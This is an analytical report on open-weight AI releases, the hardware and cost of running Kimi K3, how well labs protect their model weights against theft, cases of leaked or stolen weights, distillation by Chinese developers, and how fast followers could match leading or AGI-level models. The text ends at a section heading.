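Anyone with the weights can see a model's size and design, but not how its developer arrived at them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the document published with the model, describes the network in detail and claims its new design makes training about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for Kimi K2. A copy of the weights doesn't come with the training text, the reinforcement learning tasks and their checkers, a record of failed experiments, or the chips for another training run.

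A company that depends on someone else's weights has to wait for the next release or learn to pretrain models itself. The model it already has can help with pretraining by writing code for the company's researchers, cleaning data, and generating as many training examples as the company wants. An already competent developer would gain the most, because it has the staff and chips to use this help.

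### How much hardware does Kimi K3 need?

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, 16 times as many as GPT-3. Moonshot stores most of them in a 4-bit format, which also attaches an 8-bit scaling number to every block of 32 weights, for an average of 4.25 bits per weight. At that average, the full model would take up 2.8 trillion × 4.25 / 8 bytes, or about 1,490 GB. Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, gives the size as 1,561 GB. The extra 70 GB or so probably comes from parts of the network that Moonshot stores more precisely.

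The computation per token is modest by comparison. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 104 billion of its weights on each token, which takes about 208 billion operations (two per weight). GPT-3 needed 350 billion. But K3 chooses a different 16 of its 896 experts from one token to the next, so all 896 have to be in fast memory, which makes memory the main obstacle to running it.

| GPUs | Memory per GPU | Total memory | Does K3 fit? |
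|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Nvidia B200 | about 180 GB | 1,440 GB | No |
| 8 AMD MI355X or Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | 2,304 GB | Yes |
| 32 Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 2,560 GB | Yes |

AMD confirms that eight of its MI355X chips can hold both the weights and the data the model needs while it runs. On the older H100, the smallest set-up that Spheron describes uses 32 GPUs. At $2 per GPU hour, that costs $64 an hour, about $1,500 a day or $560,000 a year. Running a single copy of BLOOM cost $240 a day in 2022, so running one of the best open models has become about six times as expensive. A small company or a criminal group could still easily afford it, and could rent the machines for only a few days.

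Serving many people takes more hardware, and Moonshot recommends clusters of at least 64 accelerators for commercial use, according to Northflank, another hosting company. A Chinese company with 750 H100s, about the most the November 2026 rule allows without a licence, could run 23 of the 32-GPU set-ups. Each can answer many requests at once, but 23 wouldn't be enough for a service with tens of millions of users.

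### How long until frontier performance fits on a gaming card?

K3 is too large for ordinary people to run at home. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 GB of memory, and K3's weights alone would fill the memory of 49 such cards. But a newer model may perform as well as a much larger, older one. A model with 32 billion weights takes up only 16 GB at 4 bits per weight, which leaves half the card's memory for the text it is working on.

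Epoch AI found that one RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, could run models as good as the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, the version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B released in late July 2025 scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, while OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 just under eight months earlier. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, though, the small model scored 71%, against 75% for o1. Epoch warns that the lag may be longer in practice than on benchmarks, since developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests.

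This estimate dates from August 2025, and Epoch's list of findings on open models had no newer estimate in late November 2026. It may no longer hold, because the most valued models now do long programming jobs, which may be harder for small models to imitate than answering exam questions. In AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman forecasts that a single RTX 5090 will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from March 2026 on the Artificial Analysis index, so his forecast implies a lag of around 20 months. If the forecast, which he calls conservative, is right, a capability that only a few companies could offer in early 2026 would run on home computers before 2028.

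### Who publishes weights, and why?

The best open-weight models of 2026 have come mostly from Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. These companies have good commercial reasons to release their weights. A foreign customer can run Moonshot's Kimi on its own servers without sending data to China, and a developer with few chips can rely on other companies to supply the computing power. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks AI, an American company that hosts open models, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day. That is twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

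The Chinese government also wants the models to spread. The House Homeland Security Committee says that China's State Council ordered the creation of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that leading developers can bear heavy losses because they have state investors and subsidised computing. But licences are getting stricter, and some new ones require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement.

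Meta has changed course the most. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay called "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He pointed out that Meta, unlike its rivals, didn't make its money by selling access to models. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released, because more capable AI would raise new safety concerns. By April 2026, Epoch AI was citing reports that Meta's next model would be closed, with open versions to follow "eventually". Meta has also spent far more on chips and researchers since 2024, and giving away the resulting models would help competitors that had spent much less.

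Alibaba's release policy has been inconsistent for longer. It has released dozens of Qwen models, but it kept the weights of its largest model of 2025, Qwen3-Max, to itself. Its cloud business earns money when customers use a model that only Alibaba can host. Mistral, in France, sells to companies and governments that want to run AI on their own machines, so open weights help it find customers. It released Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion weights, in December 2025, but the model was not close to the frontier.

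OpenAI keeps its best models closed, and before gpt-oss it hadn't released a language model's weights since GPT-2 in 2019. Yet in July 2026 it signed a letter against premature restrictions on open weights, according to TechRadar's *Open-weighted AI can 'strengthen safety and cybersecurity' and 'accelerate innovation'*. More than 70 companies signed, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, but not Anthropic. The letter opposes government bans on open weights, so a company could sign it without promising to release anything.

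So few companies release strong open-weight models that one company's decision can change the measured lag a lot. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026, the model was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the frontier on the Artificial Analysis index. The next-best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, was about 4.4 months behind on the same index. Moonshot's decision to make K3 open-weight therefore shortened the open-weight lag by about three months.

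Different companies' open models have caught up with the leaders at different times. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was the first open model to match the early leader of the first era. DeepSeek's R1, after an update in May 2025, did the same in the second era, that of reasoning models, and models from Moonshot and Z.ai did so in the third and current era, that of agents. Catching up took 8.5 months in the second era and between 4.8 and 6 months in the third. These figures depend on which models and tests Cloutier and colleagues selected, but in each era the result depended on one or two companies that could have kept their weights private.

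If Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek all stopped publishing weights, the open-weight lag would grow by a month every month until someone else released a better open-weight model. The Chinese lag wouldn't have to change, because those companies could keep building equally good models and sell access to them.

### How well do leaders protect their weights?

*Securing AI Model Weights*, published in May 2024 by RAND, an American research organisation, is the standard work on weight theft. It identifies 38 ways an attacker might get at a developer's weights and sorts them into nine classes, including stolen credentials, physical intrusion, compromised suppliers, and bribery or pressure on employees. It also proposes five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a developer at that level could probably keep out.

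| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources assumed for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
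| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

A state might try to steal a model's weights because theft could cost less than training. An operation at the fourth level would cost a tenth of the $100 million or so that OpenAI reportedly spent on training GPT-4, although the state would also need hacking staff and infrastructure built up over many years. RAND judged that no developer could reach the fifth level at the time, and that getting there would take years and help from national security agencies.

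Developers have said little about where they stand on RAND's security scale. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced stricter protections against criminals and other non-state attackers, but explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders and the most sophisticated attackers, such as states that target the company. That roughly matches RAND's third level, except that it leaves out some of the insiders that level covers. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends the second level for models that could give serious help with hacking or biological weapons, and up to the fourth for models that could automate AI research. These are targets, so they don't show what level Google has reached. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists security measures but doesn't place the company on RAND's scale.

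One of Anthropic's measures limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which slows theft because the weights are so large. At one megabit a second, a complete copy of a model as large as Kimi K3 would take about 144 days to leave, giving the company a good chance of noticing. At one gigabit a second, it would take three and a half hours. Anthropic hasn't published its actual limit.

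In late September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House's select committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt to access their weights. He also asked what they were doing to prevent theft, according to Alper's Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. The companies didn't immediately comment. Khanna follows the subject closely, but he evidently couldn't find this information in public statements.

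### Leaks, thefts and lawsuits

The best-known leak is that of LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion weights, which Meta announced on 24 February 2023 and offered to researchers who applied. About a week later someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies kept circulating, and volunteers soon had the smaller models running on laptops. In July Meta released a better version, Llama 2, to almost anyone who wanted it, so the leak gave the public access to Meta's weights only a few months early. The leak also didn't bring anyone to the frontier, because LLaMA was about as good as GPT-3, and OpenAI released GPT-4 less than two weeks after the leak.

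Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024, when an employee of one of its customers published an older model that Mistral had shared for early testing. In both cases, the leak seems to have come from someone who was allowed to hold a copy or had access to one through an employer. A developer's weights can therefore leak through a partner even when its own systems are well protected.

The New York Times revealed in July 2024 that a hacker had got into an internal OpenAI forum more than a year earlier, in early 2023. The hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from the forum, where employees discussed their work. According to the Times, the hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models, and no theft of weights has been reported. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but did not inform the public or the police, because it believed the hacker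 was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

Linwei Ding's case is the clearest example of someone stealing AI secrets to benefit companies in China. Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied over a thousand confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. While still at Google, he was working with one Chinese technology company and founding another. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into one system for training models. They could help a company build a training cluster, but they contained no frontier model. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors showed that he meant to benefit China's government, but that does not establish that the government sent him.

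Developers have also accused each other of taking secrets. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had taken secrets about its Grok models before accepting a job at OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI's staff in order to obtain such secrets. A federal judge dismissed the second complaint in February 2026 but let xAI amend it. She found that it described what some former employees had done but didn't allege that OpenAI had asked for the secrets or used them. Staff can lawfully carry a lot of knowledge in their heads from one company to another, so it is difficult to prove that a rival used a particular stolen file.

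Criminals obtained model weights from Fireworks AI in October 2026. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports two break-ins that month. A well-known criminal group was behind the first. In the second, intruders reached Fireworks' development machines through a cloud provider and gained access to data sets and other AI-related data. Inc. Russia reports that Fireworks' own notice lists model weights among the compromised data. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, relaying Bloomberg, adds that the first break-in had already exposed some partly finished models.

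Fireworks mainly hosts open models, whose original weights anyone can download. The stolen weights may therefore be versions that customers had adapted, though the company hasn't said which models they were. Their theft could hurt those customers badly, but it would hardly change how many people have access to near-frontier AI. It is still a bad sign for security, because ordinary criminals reached weights at a company that more than 10,000 businesses rely on.

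No state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights, and Alper writes that there are few known cases of malicious actors stealing any model's weights. This is only moderately reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. A company that does notice may keep quiet, as OpenAI did about the breach of its forum. But Chinese developers would have had less reason to collect nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude if they already had its weights. That makes it somewhat unlikely that they have the weights of a recent version, although an intelligence agency might hold a copy and not share it.

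### Comparing a release with a theft

A model with published weights usually comes out some months after a closed model first had the same abilities. A thief could get the newest model with no lag, and might even get ahead of the public frontier. Someone who had copied Mythos Preview in February 2026, six weeks before its announcement, would have had a better model than any the public knew about.

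That advantage would shrink with time. Suppose Chinese developers are 6.5 months behind and one of them steals the best American model. If it can only run the copy, its own models will catch up with the copy after 6.5 months, and the theft will give it no further benefit. A second theft would renew the advantage, so long-term access to a leader's systems would be worth much more than a single copy.

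A capable thief would do more than run the stolen model. It could generate the model's complete reasoning in any quantity and train its own models on it, without needing fraudulent accounts or having to get past Anthropic's or OpenAI's defences. It could also use the stolen model for its own AI research. Nobody knows how many months this would save, but it should be more than distillation through an API saves, and the benefit could last beyond the next few releases. The gain would still depend on how many chips the thief had. If the leading closed models are about as large as K3, eight of the latest GPUs would be enough to run a copy for hacking or espionage, but speeding up a whole research programme would take thousands.

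Release and theft also differ in who gets a copy. A release gives copies to competitors, universities, criminals and hobbyists at once. A state that stole a model would have good reason to keep it secret, since publishing it would alert the owner and help the state's other rivals. But each additional person with access makes a leak more likely, and after a leak even the newest model would be as widely available as any open-weight one. A criminal group might prefer to sell copies.

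Defenders can prepare for a release because they know about it. Government institutes such as AISI and CAISI download each important open-weight model and test what it can do. Defenders get no such warning of a successful theft, so American companies and officials could keep planning around a six-month lead they had already lost.

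## Would followers keep advancing if the leaders slowed down or withheld their models?

The best Chinese models are six or seven months behind the best American ones, but if America paused, China might take longer than that to pass it, because followers may slow down when leaders do. People often treat the lag as the length of time America could pause before losing its lead. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the US was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours. Researchers measured the lag while the leaders were advancing and followers could train on their outputs, hire people who knew their methods and see which ideas worked. The lag alone doesn't show how much followers would slow down if the leaders did.

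Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who may briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. ChinaTalk instead compares it to a racing cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. A water-skier will sink if the boat stops, but a cyclist who loses the leader can keep going by working harder and may eventually win.

### What followers borrow

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, ask what the gap would be if American companies agreed to slow down and China didn't. They divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic computing power, talent and data, and a part that comes from the US. The second part includes smuggled chips, distillation, practice tasks bought from suppliers, espionage, returning staff and the help Chinese researchers get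 from using American models. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it may contribute a lot and is relatively fixable.

A slowdown would affect some of these much more than others, and it matters what kind of slowdown it is.

| What followers get from leaders | If leaders limit their research | If leaders delay release |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs to train on | Improve more slowly | Arrive later |
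| Practice tasks from shared suppliers | Fewer new ones | Little change |
| Methods learned from papers and staff | Fewer discoveries to learn | Little change |
| News that something works | Less of it | Later, unless it leaks |
| American models as research tools | Improve more slowly | Arrive later |
| American chips | No change, or easier to get | No change |

Chips are the exception, because followers could still get them if the leaders slowed down. A Chinese developer could keep using rented Nvidia chips, and if American companies bought fewer chips, there would be more for everyone else. According to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, the Institute for Progress estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggling another fifth. By the formula that relates lag to compute (with g = 15), losing both sources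 at once would add between two and three months to China's lag. A slowdown combined with strict chip controls would therefore leave China further behind than a slowdown alone.

ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't fast-follow American developers. The estimate adds the time China gains from American advances, excluding chips, to the measured lag of about seven months. ChinaTalk puts that gain slightly above the Institute for Progress's figure of 6.5 months for distillation, because followers also save money by waiting. A developer that waits a few months to buy the same practice tasks for a tenth of the price gets the same training as an otherwise identical competitor and can spend the savings elsewhere.

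That estimate may be too short. The Institute for Progress gets its 13-month starting point from the difference in compute, implicitly assuming both countries have equally good methods. Chinese developers learned some of their methods from American papers and former employees of American companies. Without those methods, they would be further behind than the difference in compute implies.

A gap calculated from past progress doesn't measure how fast followers would advance on their own. If a developer were 14 months behind when the leader stopped completely, and could advance at only half the leader's former speed without help, it would need 28 months to catch up.

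### If leaders limit their research

In the first of ChinaTalk's two cases, American companies slow down by limiting inputs to their research, such as compute or the use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk concludes that the US would lose a chunk of its lead but probably not all of it. Part of the reasoning is that each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so giving up a large share of compute sets companies back less than one might expect.

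By the formula, if a leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, halving its compute sets it back by roughly three months, and cutting it by three-quarters by roughly six. The deeper cut would erase nearly all of the measured lead if followers kept advancing at the same pace. But followers would also have weaker models to learn from, so the leader should keep some of its lead.

These figures describe a one-time cut, after which the leader's compute grows as fast as before. A fixed ceiling would shrink the lead much more because the leader's compute would stop growing. Chinese developers have about a sixteenth of America's compute but perform as if they had a quarter. If their compute grew threefold a year while America's stayed fixed, and methods kept improving threefold a year for everyone, they would close the fourfold gap implied by their performance in 15 months and the full 16-fold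 compute gap in two and a half years.

The first figure is probably too short, because copying becomes less useful as the follower approaches the leader. Once the follower has learned all it can from the leader's models, it needs its own compute to go further. It might come close to a leader under a fixed ceiling in a little over a year, but take much longer to pass it. Both estimates assume the follower's compute keeps growing, which the November chip rule may prevent. They also assume methods improve as fast as before, although the leaders who discovered many of them would be doing less research.

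How long the slowdown lasts therefore matters as much as how deep it is. The US would probably keep its lead through a cut of a few months under almost any of these assumptions. If American compute were capped permanently, the US would eventually lose its lead unless China's compute also stopped growing.

### If leaders delay release

In ChinaTalk's second case, the leading companies improve their models as fast as before but hold each new one back longer for safety testing. If fast-following puts China about six months ahead of where it would otherwise be, and American companies delay releases by an extra six months, Chinese developers get new models to learn from roughly six months later. The balance between the two countries' released models might therefore change very little.

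A leader's best model may be more advanced than the best one it has released. Suppose Chinese models are seven months behind released American ones, and American companies already keep their best models private for two months, as ChinaTalk estimates. If American companies delayed their releases by another six months, the effect would depend on how much followers rely on released models.

| Situation | Months behind the best released model | Months behind the best private model |
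|---|---|---|
| Today | 7 | 9 |
| Six more months' delay, follower relies entirely on released models | 7 | 15 |
| Six more months' delay, follower doesn't rely on them | 1 | 9 |

In the last row, public test scores would suggest that China had almost caught up, although it had gained nothing on what American companies could build. In the middle row, the leaders' real advantage grows by six months. ChinaTalk says release delays would probably preserve the real gap and might widen it. If Chinese developers would be 14 months behind released models without any help, they would be 16 months behind private ones. Delaying releases much longer than seven months would therefore gain the leaders little more, because followers would do as well by themselves.

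The effect of withholding models would also take time to appear. A follower seven months behind the newest released model can keep learning from it for months after releases stop. Meanwhile, staff can still change jobs, and news of an unreleased model can get out.

A delay also has commercial costs. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose revenue, but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese developers. An episode in June 2026 suggests that some of it might. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that the Trump administration banned non-Americans from using Claude Fable 5 on 12 June, and that Anthropic responded by switching off access for everyone. The next day Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, with weights anyone could download and a price less than a tenth of Fable's. If customers switch to Chinese companies because American models are withheld, their spending helps pay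 for the next Chinese training run.

### The case that followers would keep going

Past behaviour may understate what followers can do alone, because following has been the sensible choice. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that a shortage of chips and good data led some Chinese developers to distil Claude instead of building their own infrastructure, "just to be fast". A company with few chips also has reason to let others test risky ideas first. If the leaders stopped producing results to copy, this strategy would stop working, and followers could shift staff and compute to original research.

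Chinese developers have the researchers to keep advancing. According to 80,000 Hours, most of the world's leading AI researchers were undergraduates in China, and a growing number of them stay there to work. *We Trained China's AI Researchers*, an article by Stanford students in the Stanford Review, reports that one field had essentially no papers from China when a co-author entered it in 2021. By 2025, a researcher at a leading company was telling the students that many of the exciting papers on training models from human feedback were Chinese. This evidence is anecdotal, but it is consistent with DeepSeek's invention and publication of methods like MLA and GRPO. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, also writes in Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* that distillation isn't the only reason Chinese models are excellent and that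 "there is real innovation going on".

Withholding models might even encourage followers to innovate. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that limits on chips pushed Chinese companies to develop more efficient methods. By similar reasoning, followers cut off from the leaders' models would do more of the research they now leave to others.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, disagrees. He told CNBC in January 2026 that inventing something is about 100 times harder than copying it. He thought Chinese developers had shown they could catch up, but not yet that they could go beyond the frontier with something like a new transformer. He attributed this more to mentality than to a lack of chips.

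However, a follower might not need to invent anything as important as the transformer to pass a leader that had stopped. OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier with the transformer, which Google had invented, and a follower might likewise succeed by using known methods with more compute. Followers' lack of compute is a more serious obstacle. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project told The Cipher Brief that efficiency can't replace raw computing power at the frontier, because developers need both.

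At a conference in January 2026, Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company passing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Yao Shunyu of Tencent thought China could catch up in that time, but he saw the lack of advanced chipmaking machines as the main technical hurdle. Executives there said that American infrastructure was 10 to 100 times larger and that this gap forced Chinese companies to concentrate on their current projects. Both forecasts assumed the leaders would keep advancing, so we can't infer from them how China would do if the leaders slowed down.

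Not every follower can afford to switch from copying leaders to doing its own research. Mint reports that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai are unprofitable and must keep releasing new models to raise money. If copying stopped working, they would have to fund slower and riskier research just as their releases became less impressive. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are better able to continue alone because they have other income and are believed to hold large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, but the four unprofitable companies have released most of the best open-weight models.

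Followers also rely on leaders to show them which technologies to pursue, and this guidance is harder to replace than training data. A source told AI Under Heaven that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now. It had also been considering nuclear fusion and air taxis. DeepSeek no longer needs leaders to show it that language models are worth building. But companies at the frontier have to choose which of many expensive ideas to try next, and followers have had less practice at this.

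On balance, the evidence suggests that followers with chips and competent researchers would keep improving if the leaders slowed down or withheld their models, but more slowly than they do now. Estimates of how much more slowly are mostly guesswork.

### ByteDance's ban on distillation

ByteDance is the best-known follower to have chosen not to copy. Zhang Yiming banned the distillation of outside models there in July 2026, reportedly to avoid trouble with the White House and out of a belief that copying Claude could never take ByteDance past it. ByteDance might drop the ban if the politics changed, but the belief about copying is a bet that its own research will eventually take it further.

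Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, has made the second argument as well as Zhang. In July 2024 he told the Chinese outlet Waves that China would "forever be a follower" if it did not close the gap between imitation and originality. AI Under Heaven compares this with the Soviet Union's chip industry, whose engineers had orders to copy an American microchip exactly and never caught up. The comparison is imperfect, since Chinese AI developers change and improve what they borrow.

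Giving up distillation does seem to set a follower back. According to Hindustan Times, Zhang acknowledged that it was causing ByteDance to fall behind, though the company can get by with weaker models while it becomes more self-sufficient. Zhang is well placed to know this and has little reason to exaggerate his own company's weakness.

The ban is an imperfect test, though, because we don't know how much copying actually stopped in July. AI Under Heaven notes that ByteDance had already banned distilling closed models in 2023, after earlier distilling from OpenAI's products. The new rule therefore mainly extends the ban to open-weight models. Zhang's remark about copying Claude suggests that some of Claude's abilities were still reaching ByteDance, perhaps because staff had broken the old rule or because they were using open models that other companies had trained on Claude's outputs.

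### What withholding Mythos has shown so far

Claude Mythos Preview provides a partial test of delayed release. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to it in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests within three weeks, but OpenAI is itself a leader and had been working independently. The wait for a Chinese or open-weight model to equal it has been much longer.

Z.ai has made the boldest claim, that its GLM-5.3 model slightly outscored Mythos 5 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find security flaws in code and confirm that they are real. Noahpinion quotes a report that GLM-5.3, released about four months after Mythos Preview, scored 84.5%, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. Nobody had independently verified Z.ai's result. Even by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was well behind at turning flaws into working attacks. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and completed 130 attack-development tasks in six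 hours, while Mythos 5 scored 78.0% and completed 247.

The available independent checks don't support the claim that GLM-5.3 has caught up with the best closed models. US government testers found it six to seven months behind them at hacking. Counting back from its release, that puts it about level with the best closed models of January or February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 may be as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws, which is already useful to an attacker, but someone other than Z.ai needs to repeat the CyberGym test on both models under the same conditions.

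In June, Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie predicted in an exchange with Elon Musk that a Chinese model would match Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. (Mint reports that Tang was talking about Fable.) In the autumn, 80,000 Hours still expected a Chinese equal within months. By early December, eight months after Mythos was announced, no independent test appears to have found a Chinese model that matched it.

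The eight-month wait so far does not show that withholding works. It is longer than the usual lag, but Mythos was an unusually large step forward, so followers would have needed longer anyway. scaling01's trend line, which made no allowance for withholding, projected that Chinese models would take about eleven months to reach Mythos Preview's level.

Followers also had other good models to learn from. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Z.ai tried to distil hacking skills from Fable before turning to another company's model. A developer that withholds its model does little to slow followers if its competitors sell something similar. A proper test of whether withholding slows followers would require all the leading developers to hold back models of the same level.

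### Observations that would separate the two views

The most informative event would be a period in which no leading company released a better model for longer than the followers' usual lag, say nine months or a year. If followers need leaders in order to advance, their scores should level off at or just below the best released model's after six or seven months. If they can advance alone, their scores should keep rising, even if more slowly, and eventually pass that model's. The scores would have to come from private tests, which are harder to tune for.

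The delays to GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 can't show how much copying mattered, because defences against distillation and limits on rented chips began to affect Chinese developers at nearly the same time. Which releases are delayed may help to separate the two effects. Kyle Chan told VOA that defences against distillation should first slow the smaller updates between major releases, which depend mostly on later stages of training. Limits on rented chips should do most damage to the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. If updates such as GLM-5.4 are also late or disappointing, that would be evidence that copying mattered a lot.

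Comparing ByteDance with Alibaba is fairer than comparing it with a small start-up, because both companies can fund research from other businesses and are believed to have large stocks of Nvidia chips. Anthropic, however, accuses Alibaba of distilling Claude on a huge scale. If ByteDance falls a few months further behind Alibaba and then keeps pace, copying gives a follower a head start but isn't necessary for it to keep advancing. If ByteDance falls further behind with every release, the other followers depend on copying for their speed and would probably slow down a lot if the leaders did. The comparison will only work while Alibaba can still get useful data from American models.

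## How soon after the first AGI could others build one, and how many?

Yudkowsky claims that five other actors will build AGI within two years of the first. This is a claim about how many will follow as well as how soon. A lag in months gives only the date of the second builder, so it doesn't show when the third or sixth would arrive. The public release dates of past models offer a check on both numbers.

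### How many developers matched earlier models

In June 2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that had probably taken at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about half its estimate for GPT-4. They came from twelve developers. Seven were American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) and three were Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Z.ai). The other two were Mistral in France and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Going by release dates, six developers besides OpenAI had trained a model on this scale within a year of GPT-4's release in March 2023, and ten had done so within two years.

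But compute is only a rough guide to quality. Epoch AI had to infer many of its figures from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and it couldn't rule out that another 22 models belonged on its list. The list also leaves out DeepSeek and Alibaba, which matched GPT-4 with less compute. Judged by test results, only Google and Anthropic had clearly matched GPT-4 after one year. Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba had also matched it after two years, and a few others probably had too.

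More companies matched OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, and they did so sooner. Within a year of its launch in September 2024, DeepSeek, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Alibaba had models that were about as good or better. Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and MiniMax probably did too, depending on which tests one trusts. Meta had one in the second year.

| Model | Other developers at that level after one year | After two years |
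|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2 | about 5 |
| GPT-4, by training compute | 6 | 10 |
| GPT-4, by test results | 2 | at least 7 |
| o1 | 5 to 9 | 10 or more |

The GPT-3 row uses Cottier's dates for the end of training and counts Google and DeepMind separately. All the counts involve some judgement, but "five others in two years" fits GPT-3 well and is too low for the later models.

The measured lag also depends on the starting date. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. No other developer had released an equal model within a year of that date, and about five had within two years. If the first AGI's developer keeps it secret for a while, followers will seem to the public to have caught up faster than they did.

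These counts include only developers that built such a model, and more could have. DeepSeek-V3 was better than the original GPT-4, and its final training run cost about $5.6 million in late 2024. Thousands of organisations could have afforded that, but most had no reason to build a model when they could rent or download one.

Models of a given size took longer to become common. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* counts five models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's compute, by 2020. There were 32 by 2022 and 127 by 2024, plus 94 more that had probably passed the threshold. One developer may account for several models, so the number of builders grew more slowly. Still, the figures suggest that a few builders appear in the first two years and many only after about four.

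### If the first AGI cost $20 billion to train

GPT-4 reportedly cost more than $100 million to train, and the first AGI may cost far more. Suppose its final training run costs $20 billion and computing per dollar improves 1.3-fold a year. How long developers with smaller budgets would have to wait before they could afford to train one then depends on how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed.

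| Follower's budget for the final run | Methods improve 3× a year | 6× | 10× | 25× | 60× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 1.0 years | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| $1 billion | 2.2 years | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| $100 million | 3.9 years | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| $10 million | 5.6 years | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

The $20 billion is only an assumption. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a guess of $25 billion to $75 billion for GPT-6, made before that model came out. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts the cost of the most advanced models at hundreds of millions of dollars, with spending on large training runs growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a run that cost $100 million in 2022 would correspond to one of about $3 billion in 2026. If the first AGI cost $3 billion, a follower with $100 million would wait 2.5, 1.7 and 0.8 years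 at the rates of 3, 6 and 60, respectively.

Few developers could afford $20 billion for one training run, though Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and the governments of large countries could. *AI #190*, a weekly news roundup by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so the leading AI companies are reaching this range too. The largest Chinese technology companies and some national programmes could afford $1 billion. Hundreds of companies and most governments could raise $100 million.

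However, the table covers only the final run. Cottier estimates that the whole GPT-3 project cost four times as much as its final run. If that ratio held for AGI, a follower would need about $400 million to carry out a $100 million run, as well as people who know how to do it. Having enough hardware also doesn't mean that a company will have a model of its own. Microsoft was one of seven companies that Epoch AI knew to have enough hardware for large-scale training, yet none of the 33 models on the list is Microsoft's, though its partnership with OpenAI gave it less need to build one.

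Chips also take time to get. At $2 per GPU hour, $20 billion buys 10 billion GPU hours, enough to run over a million GPUs for a year. Even the $100 million run would occupy about 23,000 GPUs for three months, thirty times as many as a Chinese company can rent without a licence under the November 2026 rule. A large data centre takes years to plan and build. So most of the likely builders in the first two years are organisations that already had large numbers of chips, or had ordered them, when the first AGI appeared.

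### What automated research could do to a lead

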